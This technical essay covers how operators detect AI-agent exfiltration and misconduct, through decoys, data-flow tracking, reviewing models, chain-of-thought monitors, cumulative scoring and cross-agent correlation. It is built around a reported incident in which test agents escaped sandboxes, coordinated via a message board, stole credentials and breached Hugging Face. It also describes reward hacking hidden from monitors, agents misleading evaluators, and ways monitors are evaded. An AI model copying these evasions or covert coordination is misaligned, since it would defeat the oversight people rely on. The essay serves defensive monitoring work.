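A transfer volume that is extraordinary for one server may be normal for another. On 12 July an agent used a forged access token to download a private 731 MB file from a Hugging Face user's account. That volume would be 729 standard deviations above the average for the shop's server, but Hugging Face's business is hosting large files, so there it may have looked like an ordinary customer download.

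Very small thefts pose the opposite problem because they barely change the volume of traffic. According to noze, network flow logs allowed Hugging Face to rule out bulk extraction of an internal database that the agents had read. That is valuable evidence about the customer records in the database, but the logs could not rule out the loss of a few passwords. Even at a generous 200 bytes each, the 956 secrets that agents read from OpenAI's cloud systems on 19 July would total about 0.2 MB. Sending them all out would have raised the shop's hourly total by a fifth of a standard deviation.

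### Labels, decoys and data-flow tracking

Sensitivity labels help detect exfiltration by the content of a transfer, whatever its size. A company marks its salary file "confidential", and a program blocks or reports any attempt to send a file with that mark outside the company. This works well for whole files that someone has labelled correctly, but an agent rarely sends the original. It reads the salary file and emails a summary, which has no label unless the system adds one.

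A label also needs enforcement. According to Swarm traces, OpenAI's agents ignored clear warnings from Hugging Face that the data they were taking was sensitive.

With decoys, the shop doesn't have to decide which records matter. It could add ten invented customers to its table of 10,000, each with an email address that appears nowhere else. If one of those addresses shows up in outgoing traffic or receives an advertisement, somebody has copied data from the table. A thief who copies the whole table takes every decoy, while one who copies 500 records at random has a 5% chance of taking any particular decoy and about a 40% chance of taking at least one. A thief who looks up a single named customer would almost certainly take none.

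For agents, the alarm should depend on where decoy data is sent. An agent that prepares the monthly sales report may have to read every customer record, including the decoys, so an alarm triggered by reading them would go off every month. Encryption can still hide a decoy as it leaves the system.

A decoy password avoids both difficulties because it triggers an alarm when someone tries it, even if nobody noticed the theft. This might have worked against OpenAI's agents. The agent that shared 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials first checked that they gave write access, and agents later collected many more inside the company. A decoy among those could have raised an alarm as soon as an agent tested it, though Hugging Face would still have needed someone to act on the alarm.

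Data-flow tracking follows information from its source to its destination. The tracker gives each source a set of labels, and anything the agent produces inherits the labels of everything that went into it. For an output *o* made from inputs *i*₁ to *i*ₙ,

labels(*o*) = labels(*i*₁) ∪ … ∪ labels(*i*ₙ).

Before the output leaves, the tracker checks whether the destination is allowed to receive data with the output's labels. If the agent has read the salary file, its summary inherits the "confidential" label, and an attempt to email it to an outside address triggers an alarm. Rewriting or translating the summary does not remove the label, because the tracker does not rely on recognising the words.

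It is hard to tell which inputs contributed to an output, because a language model can draw on everything in its context. A cautious tracker therefore treats every earlier input as a contributor. If the agent reads the salary file and an hour later replies to a supplier about a delivery, the reply inherits the file's label and sets off a false alarm. After a day's work, nearly everything the agent writes may be labelled confidential.

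A narrower tracker might apply the label only when the output contains similar text, but it can then miss a summary, a translation or an encoded copy. One OpenAI workload received stolen data as a picture of a web page, which a text comparison would not match.

Operators can reduce the false alarms by starting a new context for each task, so that the agent replying to the supplier has never seen the salaries. They also have to preserve the labels in every system the data passes through. If the agent saves its summary on a file server that discards labels, another agent can later read it as ordinary text.

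### EchoLeak and the database theft of May 2026

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a company's emails and documents. An outsider sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it retrieved the email along with internal material. The instructions could make Copilot put some of that material in the address of an image, which the employee's browser then requested automatically. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

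The researchers found EchoLeak by studying the product, and Microsoft fixed it and said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak therefore demonstrates a possible attack, not a real theft that monitoring either detected or missed. The researchers' email did get past Microsoft's filter for hostile instructions.

Most of the usual signs of exfiltration would have been faint, because the request was small, browsers load images all the time, and the traffic passed through a Microsoft service that the page already trusted. Data-flow tracking had more evidence to use, since untrusted external text and confidential internal text had entered the same context just before an outgoing request. A tracker that treated an image address as an output could have stopped the exfiltration.

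A theft that Sysdig, a cloud security company, observed on 10 May 2026 was much less subtle but very fast. Sysdig describes it as the first intrusion its researchers had captured that was driven by an AI agent. The Hacker News (2026), citing Sysdig, reports that the attacker entered through a recently disclosed flaw in an internet-facing programming notebook, a tool for writing and running code. The attacker took two cloud credentials from the machine, used them to obtain a login key, and opened eight short sessions on a server that led to an internal database. Sysdig concluded that, after the initial break-in, an agent chose the steps as it went rather than following a prepared script.

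The agent copied the database's structure and full contents in under two minutes, and the whole intrusion took less than an hour. A monitor that totalled uploads hourly might not have reported the theft until almost an hour after it finished. If the database was small, the total might not have looked unusual.

Sysdig also identifies counting requests by network address as a detection method that did not work. The attacker made 12 requests to the cloud provider in 22 seconds, spread over 11 addresses, so no address made more than two. Counting by credential would have shown a clearer pattern. The attacker used two stolen credentials, so at least one must have made six or more of the requests, from several addresses. Elastic offers a rule that detects one access token being used from multiple addresses. A legitimate program running on a large cloud network might occasionally trigger it, but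 a credential that had always belonged to one machine should not.

### Reading without sending

CERT-In, India's national computer emergency response team, has warned of an earlier stage, that of AI agents accessing confidential corporate data. Abdullahi (2026) reported the warning on 20 October in *AI Agents Accessed Corporate Data Without Detection, India Warns*. The agency also stressed that automation can speed up the exploitation of security weaknesses.

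An agent's access to data can do harm before any exfiltration. An agent that reads a confidential contract may later use what it learned in an answer to someone who should not know it, and a detector at the company's network border does not register the read. Detecting such access requires comparing records of the files and tables the agent opened with what its task required. If the shop's coding agent opens the customer table while repairing the date code, that is worth an alert even if no customer record leaves the server.

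## Using a second AI model to review the agent

An agent assigned to fix date-handling code might also read a customer table. Judging whether the fix requires that table takes some understanding of the task. A detector that counts connections lacks that understanding, and people cannot read every run. Some operators therefore use a second language model, called a reviewing model, to read what the agent has done and judge whether the task justifies it.

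### What the reviewer reads and returns

The operator gives the reviewing model the user's request, the rules the agent must follow and some or all of the agent's trajectory, then asks a question such as "Has the agent done, or prepared to do, anything that the request does not justify?" The reviewer usually returns a score or a severity level with a short explanation. A score of 80 out of 100 means an 80% chance of misconduct only if someone has compared the scores with known cases.

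A reviewer may see only the agent's actions (its tool calls and their results), or it may also see the agent's written reasoning. Reading both is called chain-of-thought monitoring. Suppose the shop's coding agent opens the customer table during its repair. A reviewer that sees only this action might give it a score of 50. If the reviewer can also read that the agent thinks order dates in the table may explain the failing test, the score might fall to 15. If it reads instead that the agent is following an instruction in a bug report to send the customer list to an outside address, the score should be close to 100, and the reviewer can give it before any data is sent.

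OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring an agent's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The reviewer can also be weaker than the agent. For example, GPT-4o has effectively monitored o3-mini, a more capable reasoning model, for cheating in coding tasks.

A reviewing model has weaknesses that a counting rule lacks. It reads text written by the agent or by outsiders, who may be trying to influence it. OpenAI reports that agents in its tests sometimes printed output intended to mislead the automated evaluator. The reviewer also depends on the record, so a falsified tool result can deceive it. If the reviewer and the agent are the same model, they may share blind spots, or the reviewer might deliberately overlook misconduct by a copy of itself. Adding a reviewer from another model family reduces both risks,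 at extra cost.

### Before the action or after it

A reviewer that runs before an action can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for each review. Suppose a long run contains 2,000 tool calls and each review takes 0.9 seconds, roughly the slowest time Advani measured for language models judging short plans. Reviewing every call would add 30 minutes. If only 1% of the calls need review, the delay falls to 18 seconds.

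OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has a mode called auto-review, in which a second model reviews only the tool calls that require elevated permissions. The review happens before the call runs, and the system then either asks the user for confirmation or blocks a risky call. Auto-review therefore misses harmful calls that don't need elevated permissions. According to METR, OpenAI's agents could post to their main message board with the minimal permissions needed to install packages.

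A reviewer that reads a run in the background does not delay the agent, and it can use the result of each action and what followed. However, the harm may be complete before the review finishes. The cost depends on how often the reviewer rereads the record. If a run has 2,000 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, reading the record once at the end takes 2 million tokens. Rereading all of it after every 100 steps takes 21 million, and doing so after every step takes about 2 billion. Caching makes rereading cheaper, but few operators would pay to reread the full record after every step of every run.

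OpenAI's newer system monitors in stages to limit the cost. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes small classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the tool actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, although the figure varies considerably between workloads.

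| Arrangement | Delay for the agent | Cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every call first | Every step waits | High | Every call, but without its result or later steps |
| Review selected calls first | Only those calls wait | Low | Only what the selection rule picks |
| Read the run in the background | None | Depends on how often the reviewer rereads | The whole sequence, possibly after the harm |
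| Classifiers first, then investigators | Little or none | Roughly 20% extra by OpenAI's estimate | Only what the classifiers pass on |

Each stage also misses some harmful runs, and the misses add up. If the classifiers pass 90% of harmful runs to the investigators, and the investigators recognise 90% of those, the system catches 81%. The first stage therefore has to be sensitive, even if it sends the second stage a lot of harmless material. Such classifiers also require access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its model would have to rely on its provider for them.

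### Five months of monitoring coding agents

The largest published figures on reviewing models in daily use come from OpenAI's 2026 account of monitoring its staff's coding agents. The reviewer at the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking, received everything the agent saw and did, including its reasoning. The system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and reviewed actions after they happened. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI thinks a faster system could eventually check actions beforehand.

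In five months, the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations, or roughly seven a day, triggered moderate alerts, which is few enough for people to investigate properly. Many of these alerts came from staff testing the monitor.

If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million and each conversation counts as one trajectory, at most one trajectory in 20,000 triggered a moderate alert. The false alarm rate at that severity would therefore be at most about 0.005%, even if every alert was false. The rate could be much higher for low-severity alerts, for which the report gives no count.

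The figures are much less informative about what the monitor misses. OpenAI says it flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. But employees report only what they notice, and they would probably miss a competent attempt to hide misconduct too. The monitor raised no top-severity alerts, which could mean either that no such behaviour occurred or that the monitor failed to recognise it.

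The 99.9% figure covered only staff's coding work, not research evaluations such as ExploitGym. In August, OpenAI began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The low false alarm rate may not hold in hacking tests, where attacks are expected.

### OpenAI's claims about the July intrusion

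After the intrusion, OpenAI ran auto-review on records of some of the runs involved. It reports that, in these preliminary experiments, the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI also claims that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

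OpenAI gives no false alarm rate with either claim, so a monitor that flagged every action in every ExploitGym run would satisfy both. OpenAI also writes that the classifiers it uses for customers would have flagged the models' high-risk ExploitGym output as unsafe. That is probably true, but the output was part of an authorised hacking test, and an alarm that goes off whenever an agent takes the test does not help responders find the agents that have left it.

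The auto-review claim is also hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't say how many runs there were, who decided which actions were dangerous, or whether the reviewer saw only calls that needed elevated permissions, as it would in Codex. Elsewhere, the report says that auto-review would have flagged "a multitude" of dangerous actions, which is weaker than "most". Still, flagging most dangerous actions in every tested run would have given the system many chances to block an attack, if the flags came early.

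OpenAI made both claims with hindsight, after it knew about the attack and had revised and greatly expanded its reasoning monitor in response. The company acknowledges that hindsight made it better at finding this kind of behaviour when it reviewed past runs. It doesn't say whether the deployed monitor also benefited, but OpenAI probably used the lessons of July to improve it.

An alert "more than a day" ahead could still have come too late for the Modal customer. If it had come 30 hours before the first leak from Hugging Face, it would have arrived at 22:38 on 9 July, about 14 hours after agents ran code in that customer's application. It might have saved Hugging Face, but that would also have depended on the response, and staff had let a run continue after the alert of 27 June.

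OpenAI has a good argument, however, because the agents stated their intentions openly. METR quotes one agent's reasoning on discovering the message board: "We've found other agents!" METR also found agents reasoning about joining an attack that they recognised was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI describes the models as "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the evaluator. A monitor could have flagged such passages as suspicious without knowing about a particular software flaw or Hugging Face.

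The agents' openness is more striking because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts. Some warned newcomers not to look at a flag obtained the wrong way, since even seeing it would leave evidence. It's unclear whether they thought the scorer could see their reasoning. Many of their messages were also explicit, and a reviewer could have read those from the tool calls alone.

The number of agents helped too. According to METR, more than 50 had joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message on the evening of 8 July, over two days before the first leak. If a monitor had only a 5% chance of flagging each agent, and the chances were independent, it would have flagged at least one of 50 with a probability of

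1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

The chances would not have been independent, because a reviewer that misjudges one agent's plan will probably misjudge similar plans. But the paging claim is plausible even for a mediocre monitor, because it requires only one early detection among many agents. The claim about auto-review is more demanding and has less published support.

METR's investigation does not settle the matter, because checking OpenAI's report was outside its scope. OpenAI could run a better test with data it already has. It could run a pre-incident version of the monitor on agents that used the main message board and on agents that did not, then publish how many of each the monitor flags. Someone would first have to read some of the runs from agents that did not use the board, because those agents may have misbehaved in other ways.

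### When written reasoning stops being good evidence

Chain-of-thought monitoring works best when a task is difficult enough that the agent needs to write out its reasoning, and the agent has no incentive to disguise it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, called the method promising but imperfect, warned that it might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Since then, evidence of that fragility has come from training, models' growing control over what they write, and tests of newer models.

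A developer can make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence by penalising what the model writes there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) to the reasoning as well. Open discussion of reward hacking fell by 61%, while the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

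The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) shows that the 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the beginning there were 126 at the end. The number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that searched for suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement even though shortcuts had become more common.

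For comparison, in a similar Google run where the system that set the reward could no longer see the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although the affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model. OpenAI also accidentally graded reasoning during training and published an analysis, which Redwood Research mostly agreed with in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

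Keeping the reasoning hidden from the reward may not be enough. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns a reward for completing its task and receives a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Let *V* be the expected reward for the task if the agent breaks the rule, *H* the expected reward if it obeys, *p* the chance of detection and *C* the penalty. Training favours breaking the rule when

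*V* − *pC* > *H*.

Suppose a task is impossible by honest means, so *H* = 0, but the agent can always complete it by cheating, so *V* = 1. With a penalty of 5, cheating has a higher expected reward than honesty whenever the chance of detection is below 20%. If the monitor catches 30% of violations, training discourages cheating. If the agent then finds a form of cheating that the monitor catches only 10% of the time, its expected reward is 0.5 and training reinforces that form. A larger penalty lowers the threshold but also increases the benefit of avoiding detection.

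Baum argues that similar incentives can favour motivated reasoning, where the agent finds reasons the rule does not apply, even if the reward never evaluates the reasoning directly. A reviewer would then read a sincere-sounding justification instead of an admission. An agent may also learn to respect safety rules only in situations that resemble alignment training. Baum identifies an incentive but does not show how often real training produces the result, and there is no sign that discussion of shortcuts fell in Google's comparison run, which put no direct pressure on the reasoning. But OpenAI's agents faced many tasks that seemed impossible, and the incentive to cheat is strongest on such tasks.

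To deliberately hide something in its reasoning, a model must also be able to control that reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated the fact that models struggle to do this as reassuring. How reassuring it is depends on the model. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher for such control than all current models, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark did not yet exist.

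Researchers can measure how well an agent can be monitored before they rely on a monitor. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues propose three kinds of evaluation, based on interventions, the process behind an answer, and properties of the outcome. In an intervention test, researchers might give the agent a hint that changes its answer, then check whether a monitor can detect the hint's influence from the agent's reasoning. Each new model needs to be tested again because monitorability can fall between versions.

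Monitorability fell with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding of a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. OpenAI's safety overview concludes that models of this class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. OpenAI suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, but a model can misbehave less often and still be harder to catch when it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish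 reliability across settings". The later system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that this model was better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests.

Reviewers should give more weight to reasoning that incriminates an agent than to reasoning that clears it. If an agent writes that it is about to use a stolen password, that is strong evidence of misbehaviour. A harmless explanation is weak evidence of good behaviour, especially if training may have shaped how the agent explains itself. An operator can have one reviewer score how suspicious the actions are on their own and another score them with the reasoning included. If a shop's agent sends a customer list to an unknown address and its explanation lowers the score from 90 to 10, someone should check the explanation against the developer's request before accepting the lower score.

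## Connecting weak signals across long runs and many agents

A reviewing model can check a suspicious step against the developer's request, but a long run can go wrong without one. Suppose the shop's coding agent spends a week on a larger repair. On Monday it opens the settings file to find out why a database test fails. On Tuesday it copies 500 real orders into a test file, because the failure occurs only with real addresses. On Wednesday it gets permission to publish builds, and on Friday it publishes one. Each step has a good reason, but the build includes the test file, so every contractor with access to the package server can now read customers' addresses.

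A monitor that checks only Friday's upload will probably pass it, because publishing a build is normal and the mistake was made on Tuesday.

Checking steps separately also works poorly against an agent that keeps trying. Hatagale argues in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that scoring one tool call at a time can stop an attacker who has to be careful, but not one that can keep going after thousands of failures. If a check independently blocks 99.9% of harmful calls, an agent that makes 1,000 attempts still has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The 999 or so blocked calls would be strong evidence of misconduct, but only if the monitor records and connects them.

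Longer runs also give an agent more time to misbehave. OpenAI found that the longer its agents could work on ExploitGym tasks, the more likely they were to probe their sandboxes and join the message board.

### What to group and how long to keep it

Before a monitor can add up evidence, someone has to decide which events belong together.

| Group events by | What this connects | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
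| Session | All the steps of one run | The agent restarts, or hands work to another agent |
| Account | Several runs for the same user | Many agents share a login, or one attacker has several accounts |
| Credential | Uses of one stolen key from many addresses | The intruder switches to another key |
| Machine | The agent's actions and those of programs it started | The agent moves between short-lived machines |
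| Destination | Different agents sending data to the same place | Unrelated work uses the same popular service |

Some of these groupings would have failed against the Hugging Face intrusion. According to *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's timeline by the software company ZenML, each new sandbox started with a new identity and a random machine name, and the agent then rebuilt its tools and continued. A monitor that grouped events by session or machine would have split the intrusion into many short histories, most of them unremarkable.

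Grouping by credential would have connected more of the activity. ZenML reports that Hugging Face has since added tools to flag access tokens used from unexpected places. But the agents also stole a key that let them issue themselves valid new tokens. A monitor would have to group these tokens by the key that signed them or the account they represented to connect them.

An operator can use several groupings at once and add each event to every group it belongs to. The monitor should not then add the groups' totals together, because that would count the same events more than once.

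Operators also have to choose how long to keep the evidence. A passage of Hugging Face's timeline reproduced by skybrian-links describes an agent that repeatedly returned to earlier leads, so a monitor that cleared its records every hour would have been unable to link the visits. Some intrusions, such as the one that used SesameOp, last for months. A running score for each group takes up almost no space, so operators can keep it much longer than full transcripts.

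### The cumulative-sum rule

A monitor that adds up weak evidence needs a measure of how much each step counts. One measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the step if the agent is misbehaving divided by its probability if the agent is working normally. Suppose 10% of the steps in normal runs open a folder the task does not require, and 12% of the steps in runs with misconduct do so. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, which on its own is almost no evidence of misconduct.

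If the steps are independent, their ratios multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the monitor can keep a running total. The cumulative-sum rule, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for industrial inspection, is

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + log₂[P(step *n* | misconduct) / P(step *n* | normal work)]),

starting from *S*₀ = 0. The monitor raises an alarm when *S*ₙ reaches a threshold *h*. With logarithms to base 2, the total is in bits, and each extra bit doubles the combined ratio.

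| Consecutive steps with a ratio of 1.2 | Combined ratio | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 bits |
| 10 | 6.2 | 2.6 bits |
| 20 | 38 | 5.3 bits |
| 40 | 1,470 | 10.5 bits |

With a threshold of 10 bits, the alarm goes off at step 39. A monitor that resets every ten steps never accumulates more than 2.6 bits, even if the agent continues in the same way for a month. Its operator could lower the threshold to 2.5 bits, but the monitor would then raise alarms over evidence only about six times as likely under misconduct as under normal work.

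The total never goes below zero because earlier good behaviour should not cancel out later misconduct. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps that are each 0.9 times as likely under misconduct as under normal behaviour. Without the lower limit, its total would fall to −30.4 bits. If it then took steps with a ratio of 1.2, it would need 154 of them to reach the threshold instead of 39. An agent that worked honestly for a week before someone hijacked it could therefore misbehave for much longer before reaching the threshold if the total had no lower limit.

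An operator may still want old evidence to fade gradually, but fast fading can make a monitor miss the weak evidence it is supposed to collect. If the monitor reduces the total by 10% before adding each step, steps with a ratio of 1.2 can never bring it above 2.6 bits, which is no better than resetting every ten steps. With a 1% reduction, the total reaches 10 bits after 48 steps, only nine steps later than with no fading.

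The ratios are hard to get right. A baseline supplies the probability of a step in normal work, but the probability under misconduct has to come from past incidents, staged attacks or a guess. Small errors build up as quickly as the evidence does. If the true ratio for each step is 1.1 instead of 1.2, forty steps give a combined ratio of 45, not 1,470. If an agent misbehaves in a way the operator did not consider, its steps may have ratios below 1 and the total may stay near zero.

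If misconduct is rare enough, an agent with a combined ratio of 1,470 may well be honest. A longer run also gives an honest agent more chances to reach any given threshold.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The calculation assumes that steps are independent given whether the agent is misbehaving or working normally, but real steps often are not. Suppose a wrong setting makes the shop's agent request the same blocked address 40 times. If each request has a ratio of 1.2, the monitor reaches 10.5 bits and raises an alarm, although all 40 requests have one harmless cause. The correct total may be little more than the 0.3 bits from the first request.

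Several sensors can cause the same error if one event is counted once per sensor. For example, a host sensor, a network gateway and a cloud log may all record one upload. If each entry has a likelihood ratio of 4, multiplying them gives 64, which counts the same upload three times. If the sensors are independent, the entries help confirm that the upload happened, but they do not make it three times as suspicious.

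One remedy is to merge entries that describe the same event and limit how much a repeated event can add. A more accurate one is to estimate how likely each step is given the steps before it. Honest and misbehaving agents are both likely to try again after one blocked request, so a second attempt should have a likelihood ratio close to 1. But if honest agents usually stop after five attempts, continuing to thirty is new evidence. What counts as usual also depends on the model. OpenAI reports that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task, so a baseline for them would have to treat persistence as normal.

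Assuming independence can also understate the evidence. Reading a password and contacting a new address might each have a ratio of 2, because agents often do either for good reasons. Doing one right after the other could have a ratio of 50, but multiplying the separate ratios would give only 4. A monitor can score such a pair as one event, but it should not then count the two actions separately as well.

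### Hugging Face's correlation pipeline

Hugging Face says it detected the July intrusion with a system in which a language model triages its security telemetry to separate real signals from the daily noise. Correlating those signals flagged the compromise.

The disclosure omits the model used for triage, the pipeline's methods for grouping and scoring events, the alert threshold and the frequency of false alerts. It also omits the time of the first correlated alert, which makes it hard to judge how well the pipeline worked. An alert would be a considerable success if it came after 200 actions but not if it came after 15,000.

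The signals were hard to connect. In the passage reproduced by skybrian-links, Hugging Face describes thousands of weak signals spread over several systems, with the successful path hidden among thousands of failed ones. Investigators sorted the roughly 17,600 recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters. According to Hatagale, only 56 of the actions were exfiltration. Someone who read 100 of the recovered actions at random would have had a 27% chance of finding at least one of those 56. The staff on duty had a harder task, because investigators compiled the list only afterwards.

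SANS, a security training organisation, published Rob T. Lee's summary of a separate post-mortem he co-wrote. Lee writes that the agents' reconnaissance appeared as low-confidence probes that individually fell below the thresholds for escalation. A running total is meant to catch such probes, but it works only if they reach it. If the triage model discards every event with a ratio below 2, forty events with a ratio of 1.2 add nothing to the total. Triage should therefore lower the priority of weak signals without deleting them. Hugging Face does not state in its disclosure whether its pipeline does this.

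Kaspersky, ZenML and Hatagale all say, contrary to noze, that the system did combine the signals but did not rate the result as critical or page the on-call staff. Hatagale calls this "an escalation bug, not a blind spot". All four describe the same timeline, so the three-to-one majority is much weaker evidence than it seems.

None of these accounts explains why the system rated the attack too low. One possible cause is a common design that gives a group of linked alerts the severity of its most severe member. Forty minor alerts then become one minor alert, which is tidier for staff but hides the reason for linking them. The group's severity should rise with the combined evidence.

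### A spying campaign divided into routine tasks

The Hugging Face intrusion was spread over many steps because the agents were exploring. Attackers can also divide their work deliberately. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected one such operation in mid-September 2025 and describes it in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002.

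The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The group built a framework that divided each attack into tasks such as scanning for vulnerabilities, testing credentials and extracting data, then gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The group also claimed to work for security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests.

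Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It does not say which signals it combined, over what period or for which accounts. It also gives no start date for the campaign, so how long detection took is unknown. The investigation took another ten days, during which Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them. The campaign evidently used more than one account, so grouping signals by account would have shown only part of the campaign in each group.

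Anthropic was still in a better position than the victims, because it could compare Claude's work against all the targeted organisations, while each organisation could observe only its own network. But a real security firm also scans networks and tests passwords for many clients. More evidence of scanning would not have distinguished an attacker from such a firm, because both are about equally likely to scan. Evidence of permission would help, such as a client's confirmation that it had ordered the test.

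The tasks may not have been as isolated as this account suggests. Anthropic also reports that Claude kept its context over several days and wrote files that recorded stolen credentials and the complete progress of an attack. Some sessions must therefore have contained much more than one innocent-looking task. A monitor that read those files might have recognised the attack without connecting many sessions.

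Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work independently. It based this estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which peaked at several per second. People selected the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation, using stolen credentials and choosing what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

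Security researchers soon disputed this account. Some doubted that the attack had been so autonomous. Others objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders need to check a claim or search their own systems. The second objection is correct and important, because outsiders could not test the attribution or the number of targets from what Anthropic published.

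Anthropic's account also gives reasons to treat the 80–90% figure with caution. Anthropic could observe only the use of Claude, so it would have missed most of what the operators did elsewhere. It also reports that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, including credentials that did not work. The attackers therefore had to check its results carefully, and much of that human work may have happened out of Anthropic's view. The human share was probably larger than the estimate suggests, though the speed of the requests is good evidence that people were not directing each step.

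For monitoring, how the attack was divided into tasks matters more than the exact share of the work done by humans. An attack with twice as much human involvement could have been split into the same tasks, and each task would have been just as hard to check.

### Coordination through a shared service

A monitor assigned to one agent can connect all of that agent's steps and still miss a plan carried out by several agents. Suppose a rule forbids the shop's agents from sending a message to an outside address after reading a password. One agent reads the database password and saves it in a file on the package server. Another opens the file and sends its contents outside. The first agent sent nothing outside, and the second had only opened a file on a permitted server before sending its contents, so neither broke the rule.

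OpenAI's agents divided their work in a similar way. For example, some of them used Hugging Face credentials that another had posted on the message board. OpenAI reports that the agents wrote the board's messages into folder names on the package server, so a monitor for one agent might have detected only a few odd folder names.

Some agents on the board also acted as organisers. METR found that one sent about 10% of all the work assignments on the board while it was active, and that others passed their assignments on. Of 30 agents METR selected at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to this organiser. Stopping one of those nine would have removed a worker without stopping the plan.

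Even a complete record of each run would have missed some of the activity. According to METR, agents set up automatic triggers that sent information to the board after the agents had submitted their tasks and stopped running. A monitor that stopped tracking each agent when its run ended would not have connected those messages to the agent that arranged them.

A monitor that covers many agents can add up evidence that is negligible for each one. If 40 agents each take one step with a ratio of 1.2, no agent's total exceeds 0.3 bits, but the combined total is 10.5 bits. The assumption of independence is even less safe here. The agents may be copies of one model with similar tasks, so when a package server fails, hundreds of them may start probing it in the same minute without communicating.

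Shared information is better evidence of coordination than similar behaviour. If two agents with separate tasks use the same long, random file name, and neither could have found it in its instructions or in a public source, one of them almost certainly got it from the other or from someone in contact with both. A monitor can look for this by recording everything that agents write to a shared service and which other agents read it. Installing the same package from a public registry isn't evidence of coordination, because thousands of agents may do so for good reasons.

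Organising the search around files also reduces the number of comparisons. With around 1,200 agents, as on OpenAI's message board, checking every pair would take about 720,000 comparisons, and most of them would turn up nothing. On a server where agents are only supposed to install packages, the list of files that one agent wrote and another read would be much shorter. Making that list requires the server to record which agents wrote and read each file, which OpenAI's shared login made difficult.

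Whoever runs the monitor needs access to many teams' records, and a company that hosts agents for several customers may have promised to keep their data apart. Storing these records together also creates a valuable target for intruders. An operator can reduce both risks by comparing scrambled versions of file names and credentials, and opening the underlying records only when there is a match.

Many matches will be harmless. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and agents sometimes write notes to shared storage only as reminders to themselves. The monitor therefore needs a list of which agents may work together and through which channels. It would not need to raise an alarm over exchanges the list allows, but it should flag any exchange between agents in separate tests for review, even if the content seems harmless.

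The monitor has to record what kind of information passed between the agents and whether the recipient acted on it, because a count of such exchanges can miss a rise in serious cases. In one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

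OpenAI plans to make unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs a formal trigger for escalation, with the response depending on how severe the coordination is. This would address a gap in June, when responders identified the message board and let the run continue. The trigger should apply to the whole group, so that staff who find two agents exchanging credentials also look for other agents that have read them.

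## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the detector

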